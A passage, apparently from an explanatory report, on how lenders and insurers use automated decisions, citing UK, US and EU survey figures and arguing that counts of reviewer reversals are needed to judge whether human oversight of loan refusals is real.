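Neither Article 22 nor the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use the results of reviews to improve their models. A lender that wants to learn from appeals should record the reason for each reversal and track whether the loan is repaid. It should also have someone review a random sample of the refused applicants who didn't appeal, because most of the mistakes may be among them. Suppose 200 of 4,000 refused applicants appeal, and reviewers reverse 30% of those refusals, or 60. If reviewers would reverse 4% of the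 refusals in the sample, that implies another 152 mistakes among the 3,800 applicants who didn't appeal.

### How many systems decide alone

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures are two years old and may be out of date.

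The survey's 2% figure is a share of AI uses, not of decisions. A bank might have 50 AI systems, of which 49 help staff search documents, write code or answer questions, and one refuses 100,000 loan applications a year without human review. Only 2% of the bank's systems would be fully autonomous, but that one system could make all of its lending decisions. The survey is therefore consistent with Upstart's report that more than 90% of the loans on its platform are fully automated.

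Surveys of American life insurers come closer to measuring how many decisions are automated. In the Gen Re and Munich Re surveys, about 11% to 12% of applications in 2024 were eligible for, or received, a decision with no underwriter. State regulators have asked more about adoption than about decisions. Of 161 life insurers that answered a National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey published in 2023, 58% used AI or machine learning or were planning or exploring its use. In Europe, the insurance supervisor EIOPA reported in 2024 that half of non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers already used AI. These adoption figures do not separate insurers that use AI to refuse applicants from those that use it only to sort mail.

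According to a 2026 Deloitte report cited in the American Banker opinion piece, close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature system for governing them. Deloitte surveyed companies in general, so the figures for banks and insurers could be quite different.

Firms' descriptions of human oversight are also hard to interpret without counts of what reviewers did. If one lender's staff review 10,000 refusals and reverse 300, and another's review 10,000 and reverse none, both lenders could truthfully report a human in the loop. The second lender may have an excellent model, or its reviewers may accept whatever the model decides. A survey could begin to distinguish these cases by asking how many decisions reviewers reversed and how the resulting loans turned out.
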